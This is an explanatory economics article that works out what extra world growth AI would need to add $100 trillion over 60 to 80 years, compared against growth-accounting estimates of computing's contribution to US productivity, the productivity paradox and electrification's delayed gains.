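# AI growth forecasts and the economic record of computing: what $100 trillion over 60 to 80 years would take

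## What "$100 trillion over 60 to 80 years" can mean

Electronic computers entered commercial use in the early 1950s and took 60 to 80 years to spread from a few government offices and banks to nearly every workplace and pocket. Economists have long tried to estimate how much computers added to world output. The same question applies to artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work such as writing, programming and diagnosis. Could it add as much as computing did, or more, in the coming decades? A round figure to test is $100 trillion over a similar span.

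The phrase leaves out most of what a forecast has to state. The $100 trillion could be a total or a yearly amount, it could include inflation or leave it out, and some of it might have arrived without AI. Depending on how one fills the gaps, AI would have to raise world growth by anything from a hundredth of a percentage point a year to about a fifth of a point. (A percentage point is the unit for differences between rates: growth that rises from 2% to 3% has risen by one point.)

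### The measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, with nothing counted twice. If a mill sells flour to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the bread for $3, GDP rises by $3, although the two firms' sales total $4. "Real" GDP is adjusted for inflation.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) measures world output in two ways. Its April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) forecasts 2026 output of $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By October, the IMF had raised its market-rate forecast to more than $128 trillion, including $32.64 trillion for the United States, according to Voronoi's chart *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

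Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more equipment, which economists call capital deepening, and when the same workers and equipment produce more. The second source is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. A firm that buys faster computers deepens its capital. If it then reorganises its warehouse around them and ships more goods with the same staff and machines, its TFP rises.

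GDP equals hours worked times output per hour, or labour productivity. If AI doesn't change total hours, adding a tenth of a percentage point to labour productivity growth adds the same amount to GDP growth. If people work fewer hours because of AI, it adds less to GDP than to productivity. Hours may well change. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, expects AI to augment, downgrade or eliminate around 40% of jobs worldwide, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

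The baseline is the path the economy would have followed without the technology, and only output above it counts as a gain. The gain can be a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output followed by growth at the old rate, or a growth effect, which is a lasting increase in the growth rate. The level effect looks much larger over a few years, but growth effects compound. An extra tenth of a point a year overtakes a one-time 10% rise after about 98 years.

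Sums spread over decades also need to be valued at a common date. The present value, or worth today, of an amount due in *t* years is that amount divided by (1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 5%, $100 due in 70 years is worth $3.29 now.

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and most economists would put computers in the same class. Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is a much stronger condition, so someone can think AI is a general-purpose technology and still doubt that it will be transformative.

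### Where the two numbers circulate

A well-known use of the $100 trillion figure comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, whose processors run most large AI systems. Opening the company's GTC conference on 16 March 2026, Huang thanked the sponsors and said there was "probably 100% of the $100 trillion of industry here" (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). He was describing who had come, and his next sentence gave the number of sponsoring companies as 450. The figure is roughly the size of the world economy a few years earlier. The IMF puts world GDP at $98.4 trillion in 2021 and $102.7 trillion in 2022. Huang's figure is not an estimate of what AI will add, and it is already about a fifth below current world output.

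The 60 years also come from Huang. Later in the same keynote, he dates the computing era to IBM's System/360, a family of general-purpose computers from the mid-1960s, "60 years ago". He had used the number in December 2025, when he said in SiliconANGLE's *TheCUBE exclusive with Jensen Huang* (2025) that the industry was reinventing computing "for the first time in literally 60 years". Both statements refer to the past 60 years. Looking ahead, he expects the world to modernise its computers "over the course of the next decade". The growth he promised in that interview was for the semiconductor industry.

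The 80-year figure comes from Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In Latent Space's podcast *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (3 April 2026), he argued that AI is the payoff of an "80-year overnight success". The a16z page for the recording, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), traces AI "from its origins in 1943", the year of the first paper on artificial neural networks, so this span also lies in the past and consists of the years of research before the present boom. According to the same page, he thinks both utopians and doomers are too optimistic about the speed of change, given the "messy reality of 8 billion people".

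Neither man predicted in these appearances that AI will bring $100 trillion over the lifetime of a technology like computing, though their remarks can sound that way side by side. The idea is still worth examining because we can compare it with the economic record of computing.

### Four readings of the $100 trillion

The arithmetic takes four inputs. Let world GDP be $128 trillion today, let it grow by 2.5% a year in real terms without AI, let the horizon be 70 years, the middle of the range, and let the discount rate be 5%. The growth rate follows the IMF, whose April forecast for the world at market exchange rates is 2.6% in 2026 and 2.4% in 2031. All sums are in today's prices. If AI adds *x* to the growth rate every year, then

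extra output in year *t* = $128 trillion × [(1.025 + *x*)^*t* − 1.025^*t*]

If *x* is a tenth of a percentage point, the extra output is $128 billion in the first year, $1.6 trillion in the tenth and $51 trillion in the seventieth. Almost all of the extra output comes late in the period.

The $100 trillion could mean the total output AI adds over the 70 years, without discounting later years. That would be a very modest forecast. On the baseline, the world will produce about $24,300 trillion in that time, and $100 trillion is 0.4% of it. Adding 0.009 percentage points to annual growth would be enough. National statisticians routinely revise growth rates by more than that, so nobody could detect an effect of this size in the data.

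If the extra output must be worth $100 trillion today, discounted at 5% a year, AI has to add about 0.09 percentage points to annual growth, about ten times as much as without discounting. The difference is large because half of the undiscounted total arrives in the last 14 of the 70 years, and output that far away is worth little today. Extra output in year 70 would have to reach $46 trillion, compared with $4.6 trillion without discounting.

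A stronger claim is that by the end of the period AI will be adding $100 trillion *every year*. Baseline output in year 70 is $721 trillion, so AI would have to raise it by 14%, which takes an extra 0.19 percentage points of growth a year. Over the 70 years, AI would add about $2,100 trillion, roughly 21 times the target in the undiscounted reading, with a present value of about $215 trillion. Whether the $100 trillion is a yearly or a cumulative figure therefore matters more than any dispute over the size of the economy could.

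| What the $100 trillion is | Extra growth needed, points a year | Extra output in year 70 on that path | Immediate, permanent rise in output with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 70 years, undiscounted | 0.009 | $4.6 trillion | 0.4% |
| Total over 70 years, present value at 5% | 0.09 | $46 trillion | 2.3% |
| Yearly gain by year 70 | 0.19 | $100 trillion | 14% |
| For scale: output double the baseline by year 70 | 1.02 | $721 trillion | 100% |

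The last column restates each target as a level effect, because a technology can meet the target without changing the long-run growth rate. If AI raised growth by 1.3 points for ten years and then did nothing more, output would stay 14% above the baseline, and by year 70 that 14% would be worth $100 trillion a year. There would be a boom in the tenth year but ordinary growth in the fortieth. Raising growth by 0.19 points for seven decades would be hard to notice, but would produce the same dollar gain by year 70.

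Doubling output relative to the baseline would take about one extra percentage point of growth a year for 70 years, five times what the yearly gain of $100 trillion requires. That gain, reached within a human lifetime, is conservative compared with forecasts of explosive growth, in which world output grows by roughly 30% a year. An economy growing that fast would be more than $100 trillion a year above the baseline by its third year.

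The remaining possibility is that the $100 trillion refers to companies' sales or stock market value, neither of which can be converted into a rate of extra GDP growth. Adding up sales counts some goods twice, as when flour is sold to a baker and its cost is included again in the price of the bread. Sales also measure what customers pay for AI, while the gain to the economy depends on what they produce with it. According to SiliconANGLE, estimates have yearly investment in AI data centres climbing toward $1 trillion by 2030. If investment stayed at that level, suppliers would take in $70 trillion over 70 years. Building data centres counts in GDP, but we can't tell from that spending whether the software they run makes anyone else more productive.

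Market value is further away still, because it is a price put today on all future profits. If investors want a 5% return and expect profits to grow by 2.5% a year indefinitely, they will pay 40 times the current yearly profit:

market value = yearly profit ÷ (required return − profit growth) = $2.5 trillion ÷ (0.05 − 0.025) = $100 trillion

AI companies could be worth $100 trillion on profits of $2.5 trillion a year, about 2% of present world GDP. Some of those profits might come at the expense of older firms, and world output would then rise by less than the profits. But if competition drives the price of AI down to its cost, its makers would earn little while their customers gain a great deal, and the companies' market value would understate AI's effect on output.

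### How far the answers move

All of the inputs are open to dispute, especially the discount rate. People who think of AI as an investment tend to choose a high rate because the money could have earned a return elsewhere, while people who think about the welfare of later generations tend to choose a low one because they believe a person's prosperity matters no less for coming later. A gain of $100 trillion in the single year 2096 is worth $12.6 trillion today at 3%, $3.3 trillion at 5% and $0.9 trillion at 7%. If the $100 trillion is a present value, raising the rate from 3% to 7% increases the extra growth that AI must supply from 0.04 to 0.18 percentage points a year. At 7%, a present value of $100 trillion is almost as hard to reach as a gain of $100 trillion a year by the end of the period.

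The faster the world economy would grow without AI, the easier a fixed dollar target is to reach, because AI's contribution multiplies what the economy would have produced anyway. With baseline growth of 1.5% a year, world GDP in year 70 is $363 trillion, and an extra $100 trillion is more than a quarter of it, compared with 7% of the $1,422 trillion that growth of 3.5% would produce.

| Extra growth needed, points a year | Baseline growth 1.5% | Baseline growth 2.5% | Baseline growth 3.5% |
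|---|---|---|---|
| Total, undiscounted | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Total, present value at 3% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Total, present value at 5% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Total, present value at 7% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Yearly gain by year 70 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Output double the baseline | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Leaving the doubling aside, the largest figure in the table is about sixty times the smallest, yet each is a possible meaning of "$100 trillion over 70 years". The doubling barely changes because it is a ratio. A forecast in percent of GDP still holds if the baseline guess is wrong, unlike a forecast in dollars.

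None of these baselines is certain. The IMF's forecast is not strictly a baseline as defined above, because it already includes some of AI's effect on growth. IMF economists said in October that the AI boom was offsetting part of the damage from higher oil and gas prices, and their forecast assumes that the boom will moderate, according to The Korea Times. Without AI, world growth this year would probably be somewhat lower than the published figures, so adding AI's contribution to those figures would count a little of it twice.

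Published growth rates also differ. The headline rate in the press, 3.1% for 2026, weights countries by purchasing power parity, which gives fast-growing Asian economies more influence than market exchange rates do. Either convention is legitimate, but the size of the economy and its growth rate must come from the same one. At purchasing power parity, output is $222.8 trillion and grows by 3.1% a year, so raising yearly output by $100 trillion takes only 0.08 percentage points of extra annual growth, less than half of the 0.19 needed at market rates. But $100 trillion is a different amount under the two conventions, because purchasing power parity values poorer countries' output more highly than market exchange rates do.

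Changing the horizon from 60 to 80 years has a similar effect. Reaching a yearly gain of $100 trillion takes 0.28 points of extra growth a year over 60 years and 0.13 over 80. For the undiscounted total, the figures are 0.015 and 0.006. Present value is less sensitive, at 0.11 and 0.08, because the last twenty years add little at a 5% discount rate.

The claim can mean very little if the $100 trillion isn't adjusted for inflation. At 2% inflation a year, prices quadruple in 70 years, so $100 trillion in 2096 would buy what $25 trillion buys now. An extra 0.05 percentage points of annual growth would be enough to produce that. Inflation also affects claims that the world economy will be $100 trillion "bigger". The IMF's April tables already show world GDP in current dollars rising by $32 trillion between 2026 and 2031, much of it through higher prices. Even in real terms, ordinary growth of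 2.5% a year adds $100 trillion to yearly output in a little over 23 years, by about 2050, without any contribution from AI.

Finally, the extra growth required depends heavily on whether the $100 trillion refers to the world or to one country. For the United States alone, starting from $32.64 trillion and growing by 2% a year, reaching that sum would take about 0.05 percentage points of extra growth a year if it is an undiscounted total, 0.40 if it is a present value at 5%, and 0.83 if it is a yearly gain. Those are four to five times the world figures. Growth in percentage points can be compared with the record of computers in any one country, but a dollar sum that would be a moderate gain for the world could be an extraordinary one for the United States.

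## How economists measure what computing added to growth

To compare AI with computing, we need to know how many percentage points a year computing added to growth. Economists estimate this with growth accounting, a method that Robert Solow pioneered in 1957. They work out how much of the growth in output comes from additional labour and from each kind of capital, and the rest is TFP growth. The estimates below are all for the United States.

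### An input's share times its growth

Each input contributes its share of income multiplied by its growth rate:

output growth = (computers' income share × growth of computers) + (other capital's income share × growth of other capital) + (labour's income share × growth of labour) + TFP growth

An input's income share is the part of all income that pays for its use, as wages pay for labour. Economists use it as the weight because a firm in a competitive market keeps adding an input until the last unit brings in only what it costs. An input's earnings therefore indicate how much a little more of it would add to output.

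Suppose, using invented numbers, that computers earn 2% of income and their services grow by 30% in a year. They add 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 percentage points to growth. Let other capital earn 30% of income and grow by 3%, which adds 0.9 points, and let labour earn 68% and grow by 1.5%, which adds 1.02. If output grows by 4%, the inputs account for 2.52 points and TFP growth is the remaining 1.48. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, it includes any error in the other figures.

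The same multiplication shows why computers long had little effect on total growth. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated that computer hardware earned 1.4% of income in US nonfarm business in the first half of the 1990s, while the stock of hardware grew by about 17% a year, so it contributed about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. From 1996 to 1999 the share was 1.8%, the stock grew by 36% a year, and the contribution rose to 0.62 points. In 1994 they had already argued that the "productivity paradox", the puzzle of why heavy spending on computers had not revived productivity growth, came mostly from expecting too much of a small part of the capital stock.

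Most firms own their computers, so nobody observes directly what the machines earn. Economists estimate it from the cost of owning them:

income from computers = (net return + depreciation + fall in price) × value of the stock

Oliner and Sichel put the net return on personal computers in 1997 at 4%, depreciation at about 30% and the fall in price at 34%. A $1,000 machine therefore had to bring in $680 that year to match the net return on other capital, such as a building or a lathe. The calculation assumes that all types of capital earn the same net return, since otherwise firms would move their money to the better investment. Computers lose value so fast that they need a very high gross return, which gives a small stock of them a large weight in the growth calculation.

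Growth accounting measures the stock of computers by what they produce in a year, rather than by what they would sell for. Suppose an office has one new computer and two three-year-old ones, each half as powerful, and scraps every computer after four years. If the old machines work as well as ever, the office has the computing power of two new ones, which is the figure growth accounting uses. But the old machines have only a year left, so all three computers together would sell for about 1¼ times the price of a new one.

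To explain labour productivity instead of output, economists subtract the growth of hours worked from both sides of the formula. The formula then counts only growth in computers *per hour worked*, so computing's contribution is a little smaller. In Oliner and Sichel's estimates for 1996 to 1999, IT capital added 1.08 percentage points a year to output growth and 0.94 to labour productivity growth.

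### Using computers, making them, and spillovers

Computing can raise productivity through its use, its production, and benefits that spread beyond the firms that pay for it. Economists count the use of IT as capital deepening and value each computer's contribution at what it costs the firm to own it.

Making IT adds to growth through TFP gains in the industries that produce computers, chips, software and communications equipment. Economists usually infer TFP growth in these industries from prices. If chips get much cheaper while input prices hold steady, chip makers must be getting more from each worker and machine. Economists then multiply the industry's TFP growth by its sales as a share of the economy's output. Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP in chip making grew by 45% a year from 1996 to 1999. The industry's sales were only 0.9% of nonfarm business output, but it added 0.41 percentage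 points a year to overall TFP growth.

Prices are an imperfect measure of productivity, because they also fall when producers accept lower profit margins. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, cite research showing that chip makers' margins narrowed from 1995 to 2001, so some of the apparent jump in TFP came from this narrowing.

The gain from making IT also depends on where the factories are, because the TFP growth of computer makers counts in the countries where the computers are made. A country that imports all its computers still benefits from using them. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) reports that the share of US nonfarm business output from making computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70% after 2000, largely because production moved abroad.

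Spillovers are gains that firms get from IT beyond the return on what they spend. When a retailer and its suppliers connect their ordering systems, for example, each company's system becomes more useful because the others have one too. Such gains raise TFP in the industries that use IT, but they are hard to identify because better management, fiercer competition and a cyclical upswing also raise TFP.

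### Why quality-adjusted prices matter

A $1,000 computer bought in 1999 could do far more than a $1,000 computer bought in 1990. If statisticians recorded both as $1,000 of investment, they would miss most of the growth in computing power. They therefore estimate how the price of a fixed level of performance changes, and divide spending by that price. They can follow the price of an identical model from one period to the next. They can also use the hedonic method, in which they estimate how much buyers pay for speed, memory and other features, and then calculate what a machine with unchanged features would cost each year.

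Most of the measured contribution of computer hardware to growth depends on adjusting prices for quality. *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (Jorgenson, 2001) reports that US computer output rose from $52.4 billion in 1990 to $92.4 billion in 1999, an increase of 76%, or 6.5% a year. Over the same years the quality-adjusted price fell by 87%, so real output grew fourteenfold, or 34% a year. At an income share of 1.8%, an input that grows by 34% a year adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, while one that grows by 6.5% adds only 0.1.

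Gregory Chow of IBM found in 1967 that quality-adjusted computer prices had fallen by more than 20% a year between 1960 and 1965. In 1985 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, adopted a computer price index built with IBM. Edward Denison, who had run the national accounts, argued strongly against it. According to Jorgenson's figures, computer prices fell by 17.1% a year from 1959 to 1995 and by 32.1% a year from 1995 to 1999.

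The price data for software and communications equipment were much weaker. BEA did not count software as investment until 1999, and even then it adjusted only the prices of packaged programs for quality. It used programmers' wages as the price of programs that firms write for themselves, in effect assuming that programmers never become more productive. Jorgenson called software prices a "statistical blind spot". More than a decade later, Byrne and colleagues found that BEA was still using substitutes in place of actual prices for a large part of software.

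Byrne and colleagues also questioned the official price index for microprocessors, which fell by about half every year from the late 1990s to 2007 but hardly at all in 2012. Intel had largely stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when better ones appeared, and they suspected that buyers were getting unrecorded discounts. They built an index from each chip's price at launch, and the Federal Reserve's series, using those data, shows prices falling 36% a year from 2006 to 2011. Errors like these probably make IT's contribution look too small. Oliner and Sichel point out that when a price index misses an improvement in equipment, the benefit is counted in TFP instead of in the contribution of capital.

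### The estimates since 1960

*Industry Origins of the American Productivity Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and colleagues, 2007) has the longest series in the table. It covers the whole economy by aggregating 85 industries, and its output measure includes the services of owner-occupied homes and household durables. The other studies cover only nonfarm business. Figures are in percentage points a year, and the last column gives total labour productivity growth for comparison.

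| Period | Study | Using IT | Making IT | Both | Labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–95 | Jorgenson and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 1.68 |
| 1973–95 | Oliner and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 1.47 |
| 1974–95 | Byrne and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| 1974–90 | Oliner and Sichel | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 1.43 |
| 1991–95 | Oliner and Sichel | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
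| 1995–2000 | Jorgenson and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.43 | 1.42 | 2.11 |
| 1995–2000 | Oliner and colleagues | 1.09 | 0.75 | 1.84 | 2.51 |
| 1996–99 | Oliner and Sichel | 0.94 | 0.47 | 1.41 | 2.66 |
| 1995–2004 | Byrne and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 3.06 |
| 2000–05 | Jorgenson and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 3.17 |
| 2000–06 | Oliner and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.12 | 2.86 |
| 2004–12 | Byrne and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.56 |

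Oliner and Sichel's figures for "making IT" include only computers and the chips inside them, while the later studies add software or computer services, communications equipment and other chips. This difference explains part of the gap between Oliner and Sichel's estimate for the late 1990s and the one by Oliner and colleagues.

The studies agree on the general pattern. IT added between half and three-quarters of a percentage point to annual productivity growth before 1995, and roughly twice that or more during the boom of the late 1990s. By 2004–12 its contribution had fallen back to about the old level, but productivity was growing so slowly that IT still accounted for about 40% of the growth.

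Estimates of how far IT explains the late-1990s acceleration vary more. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.05 points between 1991–95 and 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of that to IT, with 0.46 points from its use and 0.26 from making computers and their chips. Jorgenson, who studied the growth of output, reached a similar conclusion: IT accounted for more than half of the increase in capital's contribution after 1995, and IT producers for about half of the increase in TFP growth. With revised data and slightly different dates, Oliner and colleagues found that IT explained the whole acceleration. Byrne and colleagues extended the period of fast growth to 2004 and found that IT explained about half of the acceleration. Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that the whole rise in trend productivity growth came from making computers and none from using them, but he put that rise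 at only 0.3 points and treated the rest of the acceleration as a cyclical upswing. When new data raised his estimate of the rise in the trend to 0.5 points, computer making no longer accounted for all of it.

BEA (2026) extends the accounts through 2024 in an annual dataset that it produces with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). These figures cover the whole economy and show contributions to output growth, so they are not directly comparable with the table above.

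| Points of annual output growth | 1997–2021 | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Communications equipment | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Research and development | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Total output growth | 2.28 | 2.68 |

The combined contribution of hardware, communications equipment and software hardly changed, at 0.43 and 0.39 points, but software replaced equipment as the main source. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows the same shift. The computer capital of private nonfarm businesses grew by 28.6% a year in the 1990s and 6.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, while their software capital grew by 13.9% and 10.6%. The official categories may still understate software's role, because BLS now classes firms' research and development on their own software as research. BEA takes its capital data from BLS, so the research row of the table probably includes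 some software development.

IT producers remained important to TFP growth. In BEA's data, the computer and electronics industry contributed 0.17 of the 0.65 percentage points of annual TFP growth between 1997 and 2024, more than a quarter, though it accounted for only about 1.5% of the economy's value added. Computer systems design contributed another 0.07 points.

These accounts cannot separate AI's contribution to growth from that of other software. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) reports that BLS captures firms' use of AI through its measure of software capital. The 0.29 points for software therefore include any contribution AI made through software capital, along with that of other software such as payroll programs and databases.

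### What the accounting cannot show

A contribution of 0.6 points a year does not mean that growth would have been 0.6 points lower without computers. Firms would have spent at least some of the money on other things, and the method assumes that the last dollar spent on computers earned the same net return as the last dollar spent elsewhere. In the late 1990s, firms seem to have substituted computers for other equipment to a substantial degree. Jorgenson and colleagues estimate that IT's capital-deepening contribution rose from 0.34 points in 1960–95 to 0.99 in 1995–2000, while that of all other capital fell from 0.71 to 0.41.

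But growth accounting can also understate what computers contribute. Some work, such as designing a modern chip, is practically impossible without them, and losing that work would cost far more than the machines do. Growth accounting has no baseline of the kind used for the $100 trillion targets, so the contributions it estimates do not measure growth above a baseline. Oliner and Sichel called the framework's explanation of growth "superficial" because it records that firms accumulated computers but does not explain the technical progress that made them cheap.

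The results also depend on modelling choices. Estimates of what computer hardware alone added to annual output growth in the late 1990s, collected by Oliner and Sichel, differ even in sign:

| Study | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Whelan (1999) | 1996–98 | 0.82 |
| Oliner and Sichel | 1996–98 | 0.58 |
| Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh (2000) | 1996–98 | 0.36 |
| Michael Kiley (1999) | 1985–98 | −0.27 |

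Whelan's estimate is high because he assumed that a computer stays fully productive until its owner scraps it, which makes the computer stock about a third larger. Jorgenson and Stiroh counted more kinds of output, so business computers were a smaller part of the economy they measured, and they assumed that new machines take a year to become productive. Even so, their figure was about double their own estimate of 0.17 points for 1974–95.

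Kiley subtracted the output that firms lose to disruption when they install new equipment. He estimated that, because computer investment was growing so fast, these losses exceeded everything the existing machines produced, and that computers would add about half a percentage point a year to growth once the boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought he exaggerated the disruption, because his model implies that support and training costs drop sharply after the transition, whereas mature systems need constant attention. In 2007 Oliner and colleagues added a moderate adjustment for disruption and another for how hard firms were working their staff and machines. The two adjustments nearly cancelled out in the late 1990s, so the main result holds unless the losses from disruption were much larger than they assumed.

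Economists also have to decide what to count as capital. Oliner and colleagues cite an estimate that US businesses invested roughly $1 trillion a year between 2000 and 2003 in intangible assets that the official accounts left out, such as research, brands and new ways of organising work. That was nearly as much as all the business investment the accounts included. Some of this spending went into making IT useful, so the accounts recorded only part of what businesses invested in putting computers to use. Data raise the same problem today. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026) found in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* that treating the data firms collect for themselves as a capital asset raises the contribution of IT-related capital to GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 by about a third.

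### The evidence on spillovers

If IT had large spillovers, TFP should have grown faster in the industries that used it most. To test this, Jorgenson and colleagues set aside the industries that produce IT and separated those in which IT made up more than 15% of capital in 1995 from the rest. The heavy users contributed 0.03 percentage points to annual TFP growth in 1960–95 and −0.10 points in 1995–2000, so their TFP fell slightly in the later period even as firms invested heavily in computers.

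Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, describe the consensus by the early 2000s: making and investing in IT accounted for over a quarter of US growth during the boom, but there was "limited evidence of IT spillovers". They cite a 2002 study by Kevin Stiroh, who found that IT investment was associated with faster growth in labour productivity, because workers had more equipment, but not with faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

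Direct estimates of the savings from the early internet were also small. Oliner and Sichel took a generous figure for online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved 10% of the resources that conventional selling would have used. The saving was $15 billion, or 0.2% of nonfarm business output. Spread over 1996 to 1999, it was well under a tenth of a percentage point a year.

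Oliner and colleagues found that TFP growth outside the IT-producing industries contributed 1.17 points a year in 2000–06, up from 0.36 in the late 1990s. In Jorgenson and colleagues' data, industries that use IT heavily added 0.50 points a year to TFP growth in 2000–05 and accounted for almost half of the total acceleration since 1960–95. Economists who see IT as a general-purpose technology would expect these gains to come late, because firms need time to build new products and methods around their computers.

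Other explanations also fit the timing. TFP growth accelerated even in industries that used little IT, where its contribution rose from 0.23 points in 1960–95 to 0.66 in 2000–05. Oliner and colleagues found a link between an industry's IT capital and the change in its productivity growth in the 1990s, but none after 2000. The industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains afterward, which suggests that firms were cutting costs under pressure. The rise in TFP growth after 2000 also shrank when Oliner and colleagues added intangible investment to the accounts.

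The surge didn't last, either. Byrne and colleagues estimate that TFP outside IT production added 0.13 percentage points a year in 1974–95, 0.90 in 1995–2004 and only 0.06 in 2004–12. If spillovers had permanently raised the growth rate, this contribution should have stayed high. A one-time improvement, as firms caught up with what computers made possible, would produce roughly this rise and fall, but so would a burst of cost-cutting.

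These figures also give a rough idea of how large the spillovers could have been. Multiplying each contribution by the length of its period gives a total between 1974 and 2012 of about 11% of output from TFP growth outside IT production, and about 35% from using and making IT. If all the TFP growth outside IT production had been a spillover from computing, IT's total contribution would have been about a third larger than the accounts show. It could have been larger still only if other forces were holding back productivity in those industries.

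## Why computing's gains came late, and where AI stands now

American firms bought computers for about four decades before anyone could see a clear effect on productivity. Their real investment in computers grew by 40% a year in the late 1970s and 34% a year in the early 1980s (Oliner and Sichel, 1994, *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*). Yet US labour productivity grew by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, compared with 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 (*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, Issues in Science and Technology).

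Robert Solow wrote in a New York Times book review in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this puzzle the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. Productivity growth roughly doubled around 1995, then returned to its earlier rate after 2004.

Forecasters missed both the start and the end of the productivity surge. In 1994, a year before it began, Oliner and Sichel concluded that fast growth in computer purchases would probably not bring a big pickup in output growth. In 2007, when the surge was already over, Oliner and colleagues estimated trend labour productivity growth at 2¼% a year, with a range of 1¼% to 3¼%. Actual growth from 2004 to 2012 was 1.56% a year.

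Four years after ChatGPT brought generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) to the general public, AI has also had little effect on the productivity statistics. How much we can infer from this about its eventual effect depends on why computing's gains took so long, and economists disagree about the reason.

### Too few computers to matter

Oliner and Sichel argued that there was never much of a paradox. Computers made up 0.8% of the value of US business equipment and structures in 1970 and only 2% in 1993. Because their share was so small, computer hardware added just 0.16 percentage points a year to output growth between 1970 and 1992.

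They then considered whether that figure might be too low. They supposed that computers earned far higher returns than other capital, as some studies had suggested, and that they produced a lot of output that official statistics missed. The contribution stayed small either way. Counting software and the staff who ran the machines roughly doubled it, but only to about a third of a point, while productivity growth had fallen by about two points.

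This arithmetic is hard to dispute, and it fits the early part of the surge. Hardware's contribution more than doubled in the late 1990s, mainly because the stock of computers began to grow twice as fast, while their share of income rose much less. Oliner and Sichel were right in 1994 that computers would remain a small part of the capital stock, but they did not foresee how quickly firms would add computers. Growth accounting takes the growth of the computer stock as given, so it could explain the surge afterwards but not predict it.

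A small capital stock is a weaker explanation in AI's case. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 1.3% of US GDP, according to TechInformed, though not all of it was for AI.

### Electric motors and factory floors

The economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the electric motor in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. In the 1920s, annual TFP growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points, and David attributed around half of that increase to electrification.

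The delay came from the way owners had built their factories. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Builders used several floors to keep the machines near the engine, and a fault in the shaft could stop a whole department. At first, many owners simply replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then put up cheap single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But few owners would abandon a sound factory to build a new one, and engineers and managers first had to learn how to design factories this way.

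Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, sees the same pattern with the internet. Barnes & Noble used it to track inventory and help customers find books on the shelves, while Amazon used it to redesign bookselling. Blit told Global News (*AI is not adding to Canada's GDP*, 2026) that putting a new technology into an existing workflow improves productivity only slightly, and that AI will also require retraining workers and re-engineering processes.

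David's comparison fits the length of the wait better than the source of the gains. About forty years passed between the first commercial computers and the surge of 1995, roughly the same gap as between Edison's power stations and the 1920s. But most of the extra growth in the late 1990s came from making computers and buying many of them. David described firms getting more from the same inputs by working differently, which would appear as TFP growth outside the IT industry. That growth did accelerate after 2000, but cost-cutting explains at least some of the acceleration.

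In 1999 the economist Jack Triplett raised another objection, that computer prices had fallen much faster than electricity prices and from a much earlier stage in the technology's life. Cheap computers spread quickly into uses where they replaced something else, so the slow diffusion of electric power was a poor guide to their timing. Electricity is also a problematic precedent because we know about its long delay from the gains that eventually came, and a technology with little to offer would look much the same in its first decades.

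### Investment that the accounts leave out

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson formalized David's idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its processes, train its staff and build new products around it. This work is an investment because it pays off over many years, but national accounts record almost none of it as output.

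Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces $10 million a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how it handles orders. Statisticians count 100 workers and $9 million of output, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has also produced a new system worth about $1 million. The next year, the ten return to their normal jobs and, with the new system, the firm produces $10.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 17%, but the true improvement is at most 5%, and part of that is the return on the previous year's investment.

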